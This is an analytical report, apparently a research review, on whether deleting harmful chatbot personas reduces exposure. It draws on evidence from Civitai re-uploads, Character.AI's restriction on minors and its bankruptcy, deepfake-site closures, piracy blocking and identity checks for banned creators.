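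Copying a persona's file to another host doesn't move its audience. The copy starts without the original's place in search results, its interaction count or its users' old conversations. In the exposure formula, portable files can make the gap before a persona returns (G) very short, but they don't raise the share of the old audience that finds it again (r). The copy may also run on a different model, which could make it milder or worse than the original.

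### Graphika's survey of five hosts

Graphika's *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025, compared harmful personas on five of the most visited hosts, including Character.AI. Graphika searched each host for personas live on 31 January 2025 that sexualised minors, encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, or portrayed violent extremists.

Researchers found over 10,000 personas that sexualised minors, nearly all on one host that specialises in sharing character cards. That host had 7,140 under one label and about 4,000 under another, while the other four hosts together had just over 100. Violent extremist personas were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any host.

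Stricter hosts may have pushed these personas onto the card-sharing host, but Graphika counted only once, so its survey can't show whether the number there rose when other hosts tightened their rules. Many of the creators may instead have started on the card-sharing host. Graphika describes communities that formed to make sexual personas, and says that some have held weekly contests since 2021. A persona written for one of those contests might never have been on a strict host.

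The search method also exaggerates the contrast. Creators can label a persona openly on a permissive host but have good reason to disguise it on a strict one, and a keyword search will miss many of the disguised personas. The searches seem to have missed some extremist personas on Character.AI. Three months earlier, Gazetteer SF had found at least 36 personas of just two school shooters there, so a total of 50 or fewer for all kinds of extremists looks low, unless the company had deleted most of them in between.

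To test whether strict hosts drove these personas away, researchers would need to know when each card appeared and compare its text with that of personas other hosts had deleted.

The card-sharing host's share of exposure may also be smaller than its share of personas. The five examples there for which Graphika gives chat counts had about 267,000 chats in total, while one example on another host had 4.5 million. But Graphika chose these as illustrations, not as a representative sample, and the card-sharing host can't count chats with cards that people have downloaded.

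The evidence that people wanted to move is better. Graphika also collected the 20,000 most popular posts from each of eight Reddit forums about chatbots, covering August 2024 to January 2025, and sorted them by topic. Recommendations for hosts with fewer restrictions formed one of the five main groups. The posts don't show how many readers followed the advice.

### Banned image models that reappeared on Hugging Face

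Researchers can see what happens after a ban more closely with image generators, because they had a list of the files before they disappeared. Most uploads to Civitai, a site for sharing image models, are adapters, which are small files that teach a general image generator something specific, such as a drawing style or one person's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers 221,304 adapters, of which 33,804, about 15%, imitated real people.

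Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site partly blamed new laws and was also under pressure from payment companies. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deleting the models.

Some users spent that time making copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the original report on the re-uploads, describes volunteers who organised on Discord to download the models and put them on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models of all kinds. Wagner and Cetinic gave the reporter a spreadsheet of the deleted models, with a digital fingerprint for each file. The reporter checked it against an index the volunteers had built and found over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

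These were clearly re-uploads of deleted models, not new models made to replace them. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so roughly a tenth had verifiably returned. The counts of deleted and returned models are both minimums, and the volunteers were still adding more, so the true share could be quite different.

The copies were much harder to find than the originals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) notes that Hugging Face lacks the searchable "Celebrity" tag that Civitai had. The volunteers also gave their uploads uninformative names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity wouldn't find them. Committed users could still find the copies through the separate index, but a curious newcomer probably wouldn't have. This suggests a low r, although 404 Media doesn't report how often people downloaded the copies.

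A later study, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), measured copying more broadly, across eight sites. It found 23,947 image models that their creators advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict, mainly sexual images. About 41% were copies that one site had taken from another. An archive that lists models from other sites had 8,318 of the total, and 997 of these were still available there after their removal from Civitai. Those 997 are 12% of the harmful models in the archive and 4% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives them as 12% of the total.

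Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden mass migration from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its general content rules. They suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers published. But the archive consists entirely of models from other sites, so the spike is more likely to reflect one bulk copy than many creators moving on the same day. Creators also kept uploading to Civitai, which had 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May.

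Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived copies to just 424 Hugging Face accounts. A moderation team could review that many accounts by hand, so stopping organised re-uploading may be easier than the number of copies suggests.

It is less clear how many models of real people remain. The study found only 935 across all eight sites, far fewer than Wagner and Cetinic had found on Civitai alone before the ban. The ban may have caused some of this difference, but Wagner and Cetinic collected data on nearly everything on Civitai, while the later study used keyword searches, which would miss any model with an uninformative name.

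People probably have less reason to preserve a persona than an image model. Making an adapter requires a collection of pictures and some computing time, whereas a creator can write a simple persona in about a minute. A deleted persona may therefore be less likely than a deleted adapter to return as an exact copy, and more likely to be replaced by a new one. Personas with definitions thousands of words long are harder to recreate, as adapters are, and their fans might well archive them.

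The Civitai case also suggests that hosts shouldn't announce in advance that they will remove clearly harmful personas. They can still explain the decision afterwards, which seems to help some creators follow the rules.

### After Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors

Unlike Civitai, which removed files, Character.AI left its personas up in November 2025 but removed minors from their audience. The company announced the restriction on 29 October and limited minors to two hours a day, then less, until it took full effect on 25 November (Nolan). Teenagers therefore had almost four weeks to find another host.

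Some users clearly looked for another host. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and small hosts that advertised to them there. Dennis Colley, who launched a host in January 2026, said he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong, who built another, said his first 10,000 users came from commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. His host now has 100,000 users. A third host, launched in March, had nearly 400 users.

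The developers supplied these numbers themselves, and none of them shows how many people left because of the restriction. Luong's host collected no data on age, and some of its users may have joined before November. TBIJ cites an estimate that people in the UK make 46 to 91 million visits a month to 110 companion sites, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Character.AI's own audience does seem to have shrunk, but the published figures are hard to compare.

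| Where the figure appears | All users | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky Attorney General (2026), complaint from January | Over 20 million a month | – |
| KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), citing company filings from October | About 12 million a month | At least 2 million |
| Harrison Dupré, citing state attorneys general in November | Over 21 million American accounts | 2.1 million accounts |

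If the first two figures measure the same thing, Character.AI lost about 8 million monthly users. The restriction probably explains some of that, but adults had reasons to leave too. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of Reddit posts calling the service useless and several forums devoted to alternatives or to opposing the company's changes. A year before the restriction, one of the forums Graphika studied was already for people leaving Character.AI.

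Many minors may not have left. KQED describes the 2 million in the October filings as active users, while the attorneys general describe them as accounts, many of which might be dormant. Minors could also keep using a restricted version of the service, according to eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator. Blake and colleagues add anecdotal evidence that young people still get access.

Web traffic data doesn't show what share of chats moved to other hosts (d). Jones reports about 184 million visits a month to Character.AI's website around the time of the restriction in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. But that total combines teenagers with adults, so even a large drop wouldn't show which group had left. To estimate d, researchers would have needed to follow the same teenagers across several hosts before and after November.

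There is somewhat more evidence about how harmful the new hosts are (s). TBIJ reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found that many required only a ticked box as proof of age. Luong's platform let users connect models without safety guardrails, and he called what people were using it for "quite disturbing". A teenager who moved there from Character.AI's filtered chat would probably be at greater risk.

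So s is probably above 1 for hosts like these. If each chat there did three times as much harm, the restriction would increase total harm if more than a third of the lost chats moved there. Nobody knows whether that many did. Cristina López G, a co-author of Graphika's survey, told TBIJ that "you don't eliminate demand" by banning hosts. That seems right, but studies of displaced crime suggest that some people give up when they face an obstacle.

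### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Closing Character.AI would make every persona on it unavailable there at once, but the platform is still running despite its bankruptcy. The company filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, KQED reports. *An Update on Character.ai* warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. No published data appear to show where users have gone since the filing.

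As of 5 December 2026, Character.ai has chosen a buyer but still needs court approval for the sale. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the consumer platform. The bid is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup buyer.

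The winning bidder plans to keep the platform open and let existing users keep their accounts, personas and chat histories. State attorneys general still oppose the sale. The court will hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

If the sale goes through, it could create a natural experiment, an event that affects some people and not others for reasons outside their control. Under its terms, under-18s' accounts will not transfer to the new owner. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, much as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared Facebook comments on either side of the deletion threshold. If the younger group started using other hosts much more than the older group, losing their accounts would be the likely reason.

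The comparison would have weaknesses. Minors lost open-ended chat a year ago, so the minors who still use Character.AI are unlikely to be typical of those who used it before. Some will have registered with a false age and will keep their accounts. The researchers would also need consent to follow people across hosts, and records of what they did before the sale.

Reversing the restriction on minors would create another test. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the restriction is voluntary and that a future purchaser could undo it. If teenagers returned to Character.AI and use of the smaller hosts fell at the same time, that would be some evidence that they had earlier moved to those hosts. The reversal would also expose those teenagers to Character.AI's personas again, so it should not be done as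 an experiment.

If both buyers fell through and the platform closed, researchers could also study where personas go. They would need to save the text of known harmful personas before the closure and then look for copies on other hosts, as 404 Media did with Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet. They could start with the two large crawls of Character.AI's public personas. Ideally, user records would begin before October, because some people probably left as soon as they heard about the bankruptcy.

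Even good data from a site closure would probably overstate how many people change hosts after an ordinary takedown, because someone who loses a single persona can pick another on the same site. When the whole site closes, anyone who wants to keep chatting has to go elsewhere.

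## Do findings about people and communities apply to deleted personas?

People who lose a comment tend to behave better for a while, and banned communities usually shrink. It is tempting to conclude that deleting harmful personas works too. But a persona is neither a person nor a community, so the conclusion holds only if whatever made those sanctions work also operates when a host deletes a persona. The studies suggest five reasons why sanctions reduce harm:

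1. They fall on the person who broke the rules.
2. People who come back lose much of their audience.
3. Coming back takes effort, and many people don't bother.
4. A few people cause most of the harm, so stopping them achieves a lot.
5. Breaking up a group weakens behaviour that its members encouraged in each other.

The five reasons for takedowns don't depend on one another, so the case for takedowns could still hold if one or two of them failed. If all five failed, a takedown would prevent only the chats that people would have had before the persona came back.

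### The creator may stay

Deleting a persona removes a text, but the person who wrote it may remain active. When Character.AI deleted three personas of Adam Lanza in 2024, their creator kept the account and its personas of other killers.

However, this case differs less from the Facebook study than it seems to, because Facebook also left most accounts open when it deleted comments. People whose comments were deleted still broke the rules less often afterwards. A host that warns creators, as Facebook warned commenters, might get some of the same benefit without banning anyone.

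A harder problem is that creators can partly deny responsibility for what their personas do, because a language model writes the replies. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, different people blamed the host, the creator or whoever was chatting. Some creators warned in their greetings that they didn't fully control what the character might say. Others accepted the blame and took a persona offline to rework it. A creator who blames the model will probably learn less from a takedown than a Facebook user who wrote the threat that was deleted.

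Some creators also offer excuses for their personas. Futurism reported that the creator of the Lanza personas claimed on their profile to have made them "for educational and historical purposes", although one persona cast the user as Lanza's babysitter.

Still, removing a persona can help even if its creator learns nothing, because users can keep starting new conversations with a persona for years, long after they would have stopped reading an old comment.

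### What a re-upload loses

A re-uploaded persona should lose users without its old chat count and ranking, much as banned influencers lost public attention. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (2026) offers a rough parallel from AI-made football videos, where later posts of the same video by other accounts drew much less engagement for their audience size than the first. But nobody had removed the first video, and few people want to watch the same clip twice, while someone in the middle of a long role-play has a better reason to look for the copy.

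Popular creators can also tell their audience where to find a replacement for a deleted persona. The ten most-followed creators in Lee and Joseph's crawl had between 135,000 and 350,000 followers each. Some creators used greetings to promote their social media accounts and invite requests for new personas. Blake and colleagues report that young people also share their personas on TikTok. If a host deletes a persona but leaves the account open, the creator keeps most of these ways to announce a replacement.

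Most creators don't have such a following. The median account in the same crawl had four followers, and 2.6% of users received over 80% of all follows. So a typical persona should lose its audience when it is deleted, but this effect should be weakest for the famous creators whose personas people use most.

Users also have something to lose. In the interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), people less attached to their platform said they might switch if it harmed them, especially if they could keep their conversation history or their companion's specifications. A re-upload restores the specifications but perhaps not the history, so some users may give up. Others will look elsewhere. *Technically Love* (2026) describes Reddit users who were upset by deleted chats and characters and left a particular platform, but did not give up on AI companions in general. In the earlier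 model, this means r can be low on the original host while d is high.

None of this protects anyone from a private persona, because its only user is its creator, who can paste the same text into a new form and keep using it.

### Copying takes a minute

A persona is much easier to restore than a banned forum, and people other than its creator can copy it. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) warns that a custom GPT can leak its instructions to a user, who could then build a copy and divert traffic from the original.

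However, a creator who kept no copy of a long definition may have to write it again. If the host hides the Definition field, other users can copy only what they can see or extract from the model.

The ease of making a persona can also help the host, because someone who spent a minute on a persona of a murderer as a joke may not care enough to make it again. Those who return will tend to have a following, an attachment to the character or a grudge against the host, and the small effort of remaking a persona will do little to stop them.

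### Few suppliers, or many

If a handful of creators made most harmful personas, a host could achieve a lot by dealing with those people. Research on ordinary platforms doesn't settle whether this is likely. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) analysed nearly 500 million comments and found that the most active users were the most toxic group on Reddit, while the least active were the most toxic on Wikipedia. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that a significant fraction of Twitter users post at least some toxic content, so moderation affects more than a small fringe.

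Persona hosts seem to have both prolific offenders, like the account with personas of 24 killers, and scattered ones, like the four creators of the Setzer personas. Which kind is involved probably depends on the persona's subject. Anyone can imitate a notorious person whose name and photograph are in the news, but an original character with an elaborate backstory depends on its inventor.

Personas of real people are also well established on these sites. Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion interactions with personas of celebrities, athletes and K-pop singers. Most are presumably harmless, but they show that a creator needs no new skill or idea to publish a persona of a real killer.

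Even a prolific creator may account for only part of the exposure to harmful personas. Futurism reported 244,500 chats on the profile of the creator who made the Lanza personas. It took these to be chats the creator had taken part in, but the number is more likely the total for all the personas on the profile. Elsewhere on the site, a single persona of the Columbine killer Eric Harris had over 157,400 chats, almost two thirds as many. Closing the prolific account would have been worthwhile, but it would have left the Harris persona available.

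### A group of one

When Reddit closed its hateful forums, former members used fewer slurs elsewhere on the site, perhaps because they no longer practised using them on each other every day. A persona chat involves only one person and a model, so deleting the persona doesn't separate that person from other people.

Creators usually gather outside the platforms that host their personas. Graphika found that online communities devoted to eating disorders and self-harm were early adopters of persona-building tools, and that members taught each other to use them. Communities that make sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people) work similarly. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe them as an "entry point" where newcomers learn from experienced members. They also describe how these groups move between sites. After Reddit banned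 r/deepfakes, which had over 90,000 subscribers, in 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site called MrDeepfakes.

Closing one of these communities might reduce the number of people who learn to make harmful personas. A chatbot host usually can't close one, because the community meets on another company's platform. The host's takedowns may even give members a shared project, as Civitai's ban did for the volunteers who copied its models.

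A persona that praises a user for not eating encourages them as a harmful forum would. Removing the persona could weaken the behaviour in the same way as removing the forum, provided the user doesn't find another persona like it.

### The argument that takedowns are pointless

The pessimistic argument is that deleting a persona achieves nothing, because personas are so easy to copy that a deleted one will soon return and its users will find it. A more pessimistic version is that users will move to a worse host. Kieserman and colleagues raise this possibility, but they are discussing restrictions on what models can write, not takedowns.

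The best evidence for this comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate images without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. The study used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the bill and the closure. For each deepfake section, it combined the same site's other pornography sections into a weighted average that had followed a similar path beforehand, then measured how far the deepfake section diverged from that average.

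On one site, the deepfake section gained 737 more posts a week than expected, and 111 more newly active contributors. A section of the message board 4chan used mainly to request deepfake images gained about 3,300 more posts a week. A third site had more AI-generated posts, but no significant change in those tagged as fakes or celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity had mostly moved rather than stopped.

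Their results are good evidence that the closure and the bill didn't deter people from using the remaining sites, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved there, because the study didn't follow individuals. The increase on the first site began in March, before either event. It amounted to 737 extra posts a week, while MrDeepfakes had averaged roughly 130 a week (48,734 posts in about seven years). If the sites count posts in similar ways, its users could hardly have supplied the whole increase at their old pace. Some of it may have come from the general spread of AI image tools, which would raise the number of deepfakes but not of the ordinary pornography in the comparison.

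There was also no sign that the three sites were removing anything. The situation studied is therefore more like a persona moving to a permissive host than a host deleting a persona and continuing to delete its copies.

The pessimistic argument also has a logical gap, because easy copying doesn't ensure that a persona's audience will find the copies. Even if a deleted persona returned at once, takedowns would be useless only if nearly the whole audience found each copy (r close to 1).

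Film piracy is a useful test because a pirated film is a perfect copy that costs almost nothing to make. In 2012, British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the dominant piracy site. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) found that its users visited other piracy sites more and did not increase their use of legal ones. But when providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, Danaher and colleagues found that affected users pirated less and increased their use of legal subscription services by 7–12%, even though films were still as easy to copy. The researchers think the larger block worked because people had to search for new sites and learn to use them.

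The comparison makes persona takedowns look more promising than they are, for two reasons. A court could order the large British providers to block the same sites, whereas no one coordinates takedowns across chatbot hosts. Pirates could also buy the same film legally, but someone who wants a persona of a mass killer may not accept a milder substitute. Still, the 2014 result shows that enforcement can succeed even when copying is free.

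### Three invented cases

Each argument is right about some personas. The following cases are invented, as are their numbers.

| Reason for optimism | Popular persona by a prolific creator | Notorious killer, 40 creators | Unlisted persona shared by link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sanction reaches the offender | Only if the host acts on the account | Reaches one of 40 | Only if the host acts on the account |
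| A returning persona loses its audience | Partly | Hardly matters | No |
| Returning takes effort | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Few people supply the harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| A group breaks up | No | No | No, it meets elsewhere |

In the first case, a persona that encourages extreme dieting has 5,000 chats a day. Its creator has 150 other personas and 100,000 followers. The host takes 20 days to find and delete each version, and leaves the account open. The creator re-uploads the persona a day after each deletion and announces it in the other personas' greetings, and 60% of the audience returns. Exposure falls to an average of about 2,860 chats a day, a drop of 43%.

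Suppose the host also closes the account and removes the other personas that break its rules. The creator takes five days to return under a new name, without the follower list, and recovers only 20% of the audience. Exposure falls by 84%, to 800 chats a day. This result supports the optimistic argument, but much of the drop depends on a sanction that a simple takedown doesn't include.

The 40 personas of the killer get 4,000 chats a day in total, half of them with the most popular persona. The host deletes that one. Its users had found it by searching for the killer's name, so they search again and see the other 39. If 80% of the lost chats move to those, the total falls by only 10%, to 3,600. The pessimist predicted this result correctly but for the wrong reason, because the users moved to existing personas and nobody copied the deleted one.

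Deleting all 40 at once would be more like blocking 53 piracy sites. People who searched would find nothing until someone published another persona, and some would lose interest. Others would write their own, and if they kept them private, the measured drop would be larger than the real one.

The pessimistic argument best fits the persona shared by link. A dozen people in a group chat use it, and together they have 300 chats a day with it. It is unlisted, and none of them wants to report it. If the host does find it, the creator can republish the saved text and post the new link within ten minutes. Everyone returns, and exposure stays at about 300 chats a day.

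The group is also vulnerable because it depends on one person. If the Definition field is hidden, the other members can't easily rebuild the persona, so a ban that kept its creator away could end the group. If the creator just opened another account, the ban would delay the group by a few minutes.

### Predictions that could fail

If this analysis is right, a host should be able to confirm the predictions below from its own records. The thresholds are judgments, since there are no published figures to base them on.

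| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| In its first month, the typical re-upload of a public persona gets less than half the original's daily chats. | The typical re-upload gets half or more. |
| Re-uploads recover less of their audience when the host has also closed the creator's account. | They recover just as much after an account closure. |
| Deleting the most popular of many personas of one killer reduces total chats with that killer by less than half of that persona's share. | The total falls by at least half of the deleted persona's share and stays down for a month. |
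| After a host deletes personas of a notorious killer, most new ones come from people who had not published one before. | The host traces most of the new ones to creators whose personas it had deleted. |
| An unlisted persona shared in an outside group regains at least 80% of its chats within a week of a takedown. | In most such groups, chats with the persona and its copies are still below 80% after a week. |

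The host would have to search actively for re-uploads, including disguised ones. Otherwise its records would mainly contain copies that were easy to find, which may also be the most popular.

Comparing creators whose accounts were closed with all other creators could give a misleading estimate of the effect of closing an account, because hosts presumably ban their worst offenders, who may also be the most determined to return. A fairer test would compare creators who have just reached the number of violations that triggers a ban with creators just below it.

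The prediction about killers is the most uncertain of the five. It depends on the assumption that people who chat with a killer's persona want the killer rather than one creator's version of him. If many of them are attached to a particular romantic storyline, deleting the persona that offers it could reduce exposure much more than predicted in the invented case.

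## Making return costly: accounts, waiting periods and identity checks

After a host bans a creator's account, the creator can often open another with a new email address and publish the same persona again. The host can make this harder by asking for a phone number, delaying publication from new accounts, or checking a passport. These measures are forms of identity friction.

Account requirements, waiting periods and identity checks matter mainly when the host bans people, because a creator who has only had a persona taken down doesn't need a new account. These measures can stop a stranger from writing a persona of the same killer only by making it harder for everyone to start publishing.

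### Why free names weaken punishment

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to work out what happens when people can freely change their names. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs, round after round. Two players who cooperate get one point each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the other loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name has done.

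When players can't change their names, a mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. The others refuse to cooperate for one round with anyone who has just cheated, so a cheater gains one point and then loses two. When players can change names freely, a cheater takes a new name, and the others cooperate because they see a newcomer with no record.

The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheats. But in a large group, somebody will cheat in almost every round, by accident or because they enjoy causing trouble, so cooperation would collapse.

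The remaining option is to distrust newcomers. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. Anyone who cheats and then changes names must go through this again, so changing names carries a penalty. An eBay seller does something similar by waiting for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but sending them to established buyers at once.

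Honest newcomers bear the cost. Each time they pay dues, they end up two points worse off than if both players had cooperated, while the established player gains only one. If a share α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the group as a whole loses

**share of the benefits of cooperation lost = α / (2 − α)**

If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds, and the group loses about 5%. If a fifth are replaced, the group loses 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better as long as names are free.

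They also describe a real online support group for parents of premature babies. After the group discovered that a member had been deceiving it for months, people agreed to give a coordinator proof that they were parents. The suspicion put some newcomers off.

A persona host has more power than the players in the model because it can ban people itself. But a ban also applies to a name, and it hurts a creator only if the name was worth something. A creator with 100,000 followers loses them, but the median account in Lee and Joseph's crawl had four followers. Most banned creators lose little more than the minute it takes to register again.

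### What a waiting period would do

On a persona host, the dues could be a week's wait before a new account can publish. In the earlier example, a persona was live for 20 days at a time and returned after 5, so it was live 80% of the time. If its creator opens a new account after five days and then has to wait another seven, the gap grows to 12 days:

**20 / (20 + 12) = 0.625**

If a host takes 20 days to find each copy of a persona, a one-week waiting period cuts exposure by about a fifth, assuming that the same share of the audience comes back. If the host takes 2 days, the wait halves exposure, because it cuts the share of time the persona is live from 29% to 14%. A waiting period therefore achieves more on a host that already finds harmful personas quickly. Ban evaders on Wikipedia typically came back in under five days, so a week would be a substantial delay if persona creators are similar.

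A waiting period also delays new creators who were never banned. If 100 of every 10,000 new creators are returning after a ban, a one-week wait also holds up the other 9,900. The wait is easier to justify if newcomers can write private personas and chat with them immediately, and have to wait only to publish.

### Seven kinds of friction

The table ranks the main options from least to most burdensome for an honest creator. The order is a judgment, since no published study appears to have measured how well any of them keeps banned creators off a chatbot host.

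| Friction | Cost to an honest creator | What it ties the account to | How a banned creator might still look new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Under a minute | An inbox | A new inbox |
| Limit on a new creator's public personas | None for most people | The account's own record | Several accounts |
| Waiting period before publishing | A few days' delay | The account's age | An account opened earlier |
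| Phone number | A minute and some privacy | A phone line | Another number |
| Device matching | No effort, but more privacy | A device or internet connection | Another device or connection |
| Payment or deposit | Money, and a means of paying online | A payment account | Another payment method |
| Identity document | The most privacy, and impossible for some | A legal identity | Someone else's document |

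Waiting periods and limits slow down every new account without identifying who opened it. The median account in Lee and Joseph's crawl had made only two personas, so a limit of three public personas in the first month would rarely inconvenience an ordinary newcomer, but it would slow someone trying to rebuild a collection of 24 personas of killers.

The other checks give the host an identifier to compare with its records of banned creators. They work best when that identifier is hard to replace, but this also makes them intrusive. They can also make mistakes. Device matching could block a banned creator's sister because she uses the same computer, and a company that looks for returning users can still miss one, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

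Payment has a different problem, because a fee high enough to deter rich users from cheating and rejoining can exclude poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, membership is worth ten points to everyone and cheating gains a player one. A dollar is worth a hundredth of a point to a rich player and a whole point to a poor one. The fee must be at least $100 to deter the rich player, but the poor player would then give up 100 points for a membership worth ten.

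A deposit would be fairer than a fee because an honest creator would eventually get the money back. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits that users forfeit when an authority decides they have misbehaved, but prefer fees because people online often distrust such authorities. That objection is weaker for a persona host, which already decides who has broken its rules. However, many creators are teenagers, and some of them have no way to pay a deposit.

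### When wikis started requiring accounts

The best evidence on how ordinary people respond to obstacles comes from wikis, websites that their visitors can edit. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis on the hosting site Wikia (now Fandom). All of them had let people edit without an account, then suddenly began requiring one. Some researchers had expected such a rule to keep out vandals without discouraging anyone else.

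Hill and Shaw compared each wiki just before and just after the change, allowing for its existing trend. These are their estimates for a typical wiki.

| Per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts contributing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The wiki had 34 fewer bad edits a week but also 208 fewer acceptable ones, a loss of about six acceptable edits for every bad one prevented. Even people who already had accounts made roughly 37% fewer acceptable edits, perhaps because they had been improving contributions from people without accounts.

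Bad edits fell on 102 wikis and rose on 33. The number of new contributors fell on more wikis than it rose on, so large increases on a minority of wikis may explain the average gain. The wikis' administrators had requested or agreed to the change, and some may have done so during a wave of vandalism that would have passed anyway. That could exaggerate the drop in bad edits, but it wouldn't explain the loss of good edits.

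Even an optional request to register can put people off. *Value of IP Editing*, a research page from Wikipedia's parent organisation, describes an experiment that invited people to register before they edited. Asking before editing produced three times as many registrations as asking afterwards, but overall productivity fell by 25%. Making the option to decline more prominent reduced the loss to 15%.

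Persona hosts generally require an account already, so these results can't show what a phone check or a waiting period would do. But they suggest that a host should expect to lose many honest creators for each harmful one it deters. That loss may matter less to a persona host than to a wiki, because the host already has millions of rarely used personas. The drop in ban evasion would probably be smaller than 77%, though. Many of the vandals were presumably casual visitors who gave up at the first obstacle, whereas someone who has lost an account and wants to return has a stronger motive.

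### Location labels on X

A host can also make a false identity less useful instead of making an account harder to open. In November 2025, the social network X began showing on each profile the country or region the account appeared to operate from. In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and whose profiles showed an interest in American politics. X's label contradicted the claimed location for half of them.

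Over the next 14 weeks, the contradicted accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the other accounts' trend. The fall was 29.2% for accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no clear change for those in Europe. Chuai and colleagues think the accounts in Europe are more likely to belong to people who really had moved from the United States. Accounts that had changed their usernames posted 21.8% less, compared with 8.3% less for those that hadn't.

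The average post drew about as many replies and reposts as before the labels, possibly because few people open a profile before they respond to a post. So the labels seem to have worked by discouraging the people behind the accounts. Suspensions by X may explain a small part of the drop. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 3.0% of the contradicted accounts and 0.3% of the others, but the researchers couldn't tell when those suspensions happened.

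Experience in China suggests that location labels can have side effects. Chuai and colleagues cite research which found that displaying users' locations on the social network Weibo made people less likely to join discussions about other provinces and increased regional abuse. But experiments on three Chinese platforms found less cyberbullying.

A persona host could show how old a creator's account is and how many of its personas the host has removed. If X is a guide, the host should put this information next to the persona rather than on a separate profile page. But a returning creator's new account would have a clean record, so the label could show only that the account is new. Users would then have to decide whether to distrust every newcomer, the problem Friedman and Resnick started with.

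### Checks on creators and checks on people who chat

Most recent age checks on chatbot hosts don't apply to publishing. Character.AI's restriction on minors and Caveduck's age limit for adult personas aim to reduce how many young people encounter a harmful persona, but they don't make it harder for a banned adult to publish one.

An age check also establishes only that a user is old enough, so a 30-year-old whom the host banned last week will pass it again. The check could help enforce bans only if the host, or the company that checks ages for it, also kept a record that identified the person.

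No published study appears to have measured the effect of age or identity checks on chatbot hosts. The closest recent figures come from Australia, which has set age limits for social media. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% in late 2025 to 42.1% in March and April 2026. But 81.5% of children in the later survey had used one of those platforms in the previous four weeks, so roughly half of these users seem to have done so without an account of their own.

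This is discouraging for checks on people who chat, but less so for checks on creators. A child can watch videos without an account or borrow a parent's, but someone who wants to publish a persona normally needs an account. A host could also check only creators, which would affect far fewer people than an age check on every visitor.

### Privacy and anonymity

People have good reasons for not using their real names. *The Yes Men and the Women Men Don't See* (Tushnet, 2014) describes pseudonymity as "a way of participating instead of opting out". It discusses the real-name policy of Google+, a former social network, and the reasons people gave for wanting pseudonyms, including having been stalked. Friedman and Resnick point out that online support groups for illnesses such as AIDS couldn't function without some anonymity. A persona can reveal just as much about the person who writes it. Someone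 who writes one to rehearse a conversation with an abusive parent might never publish it if the host required a passport first.

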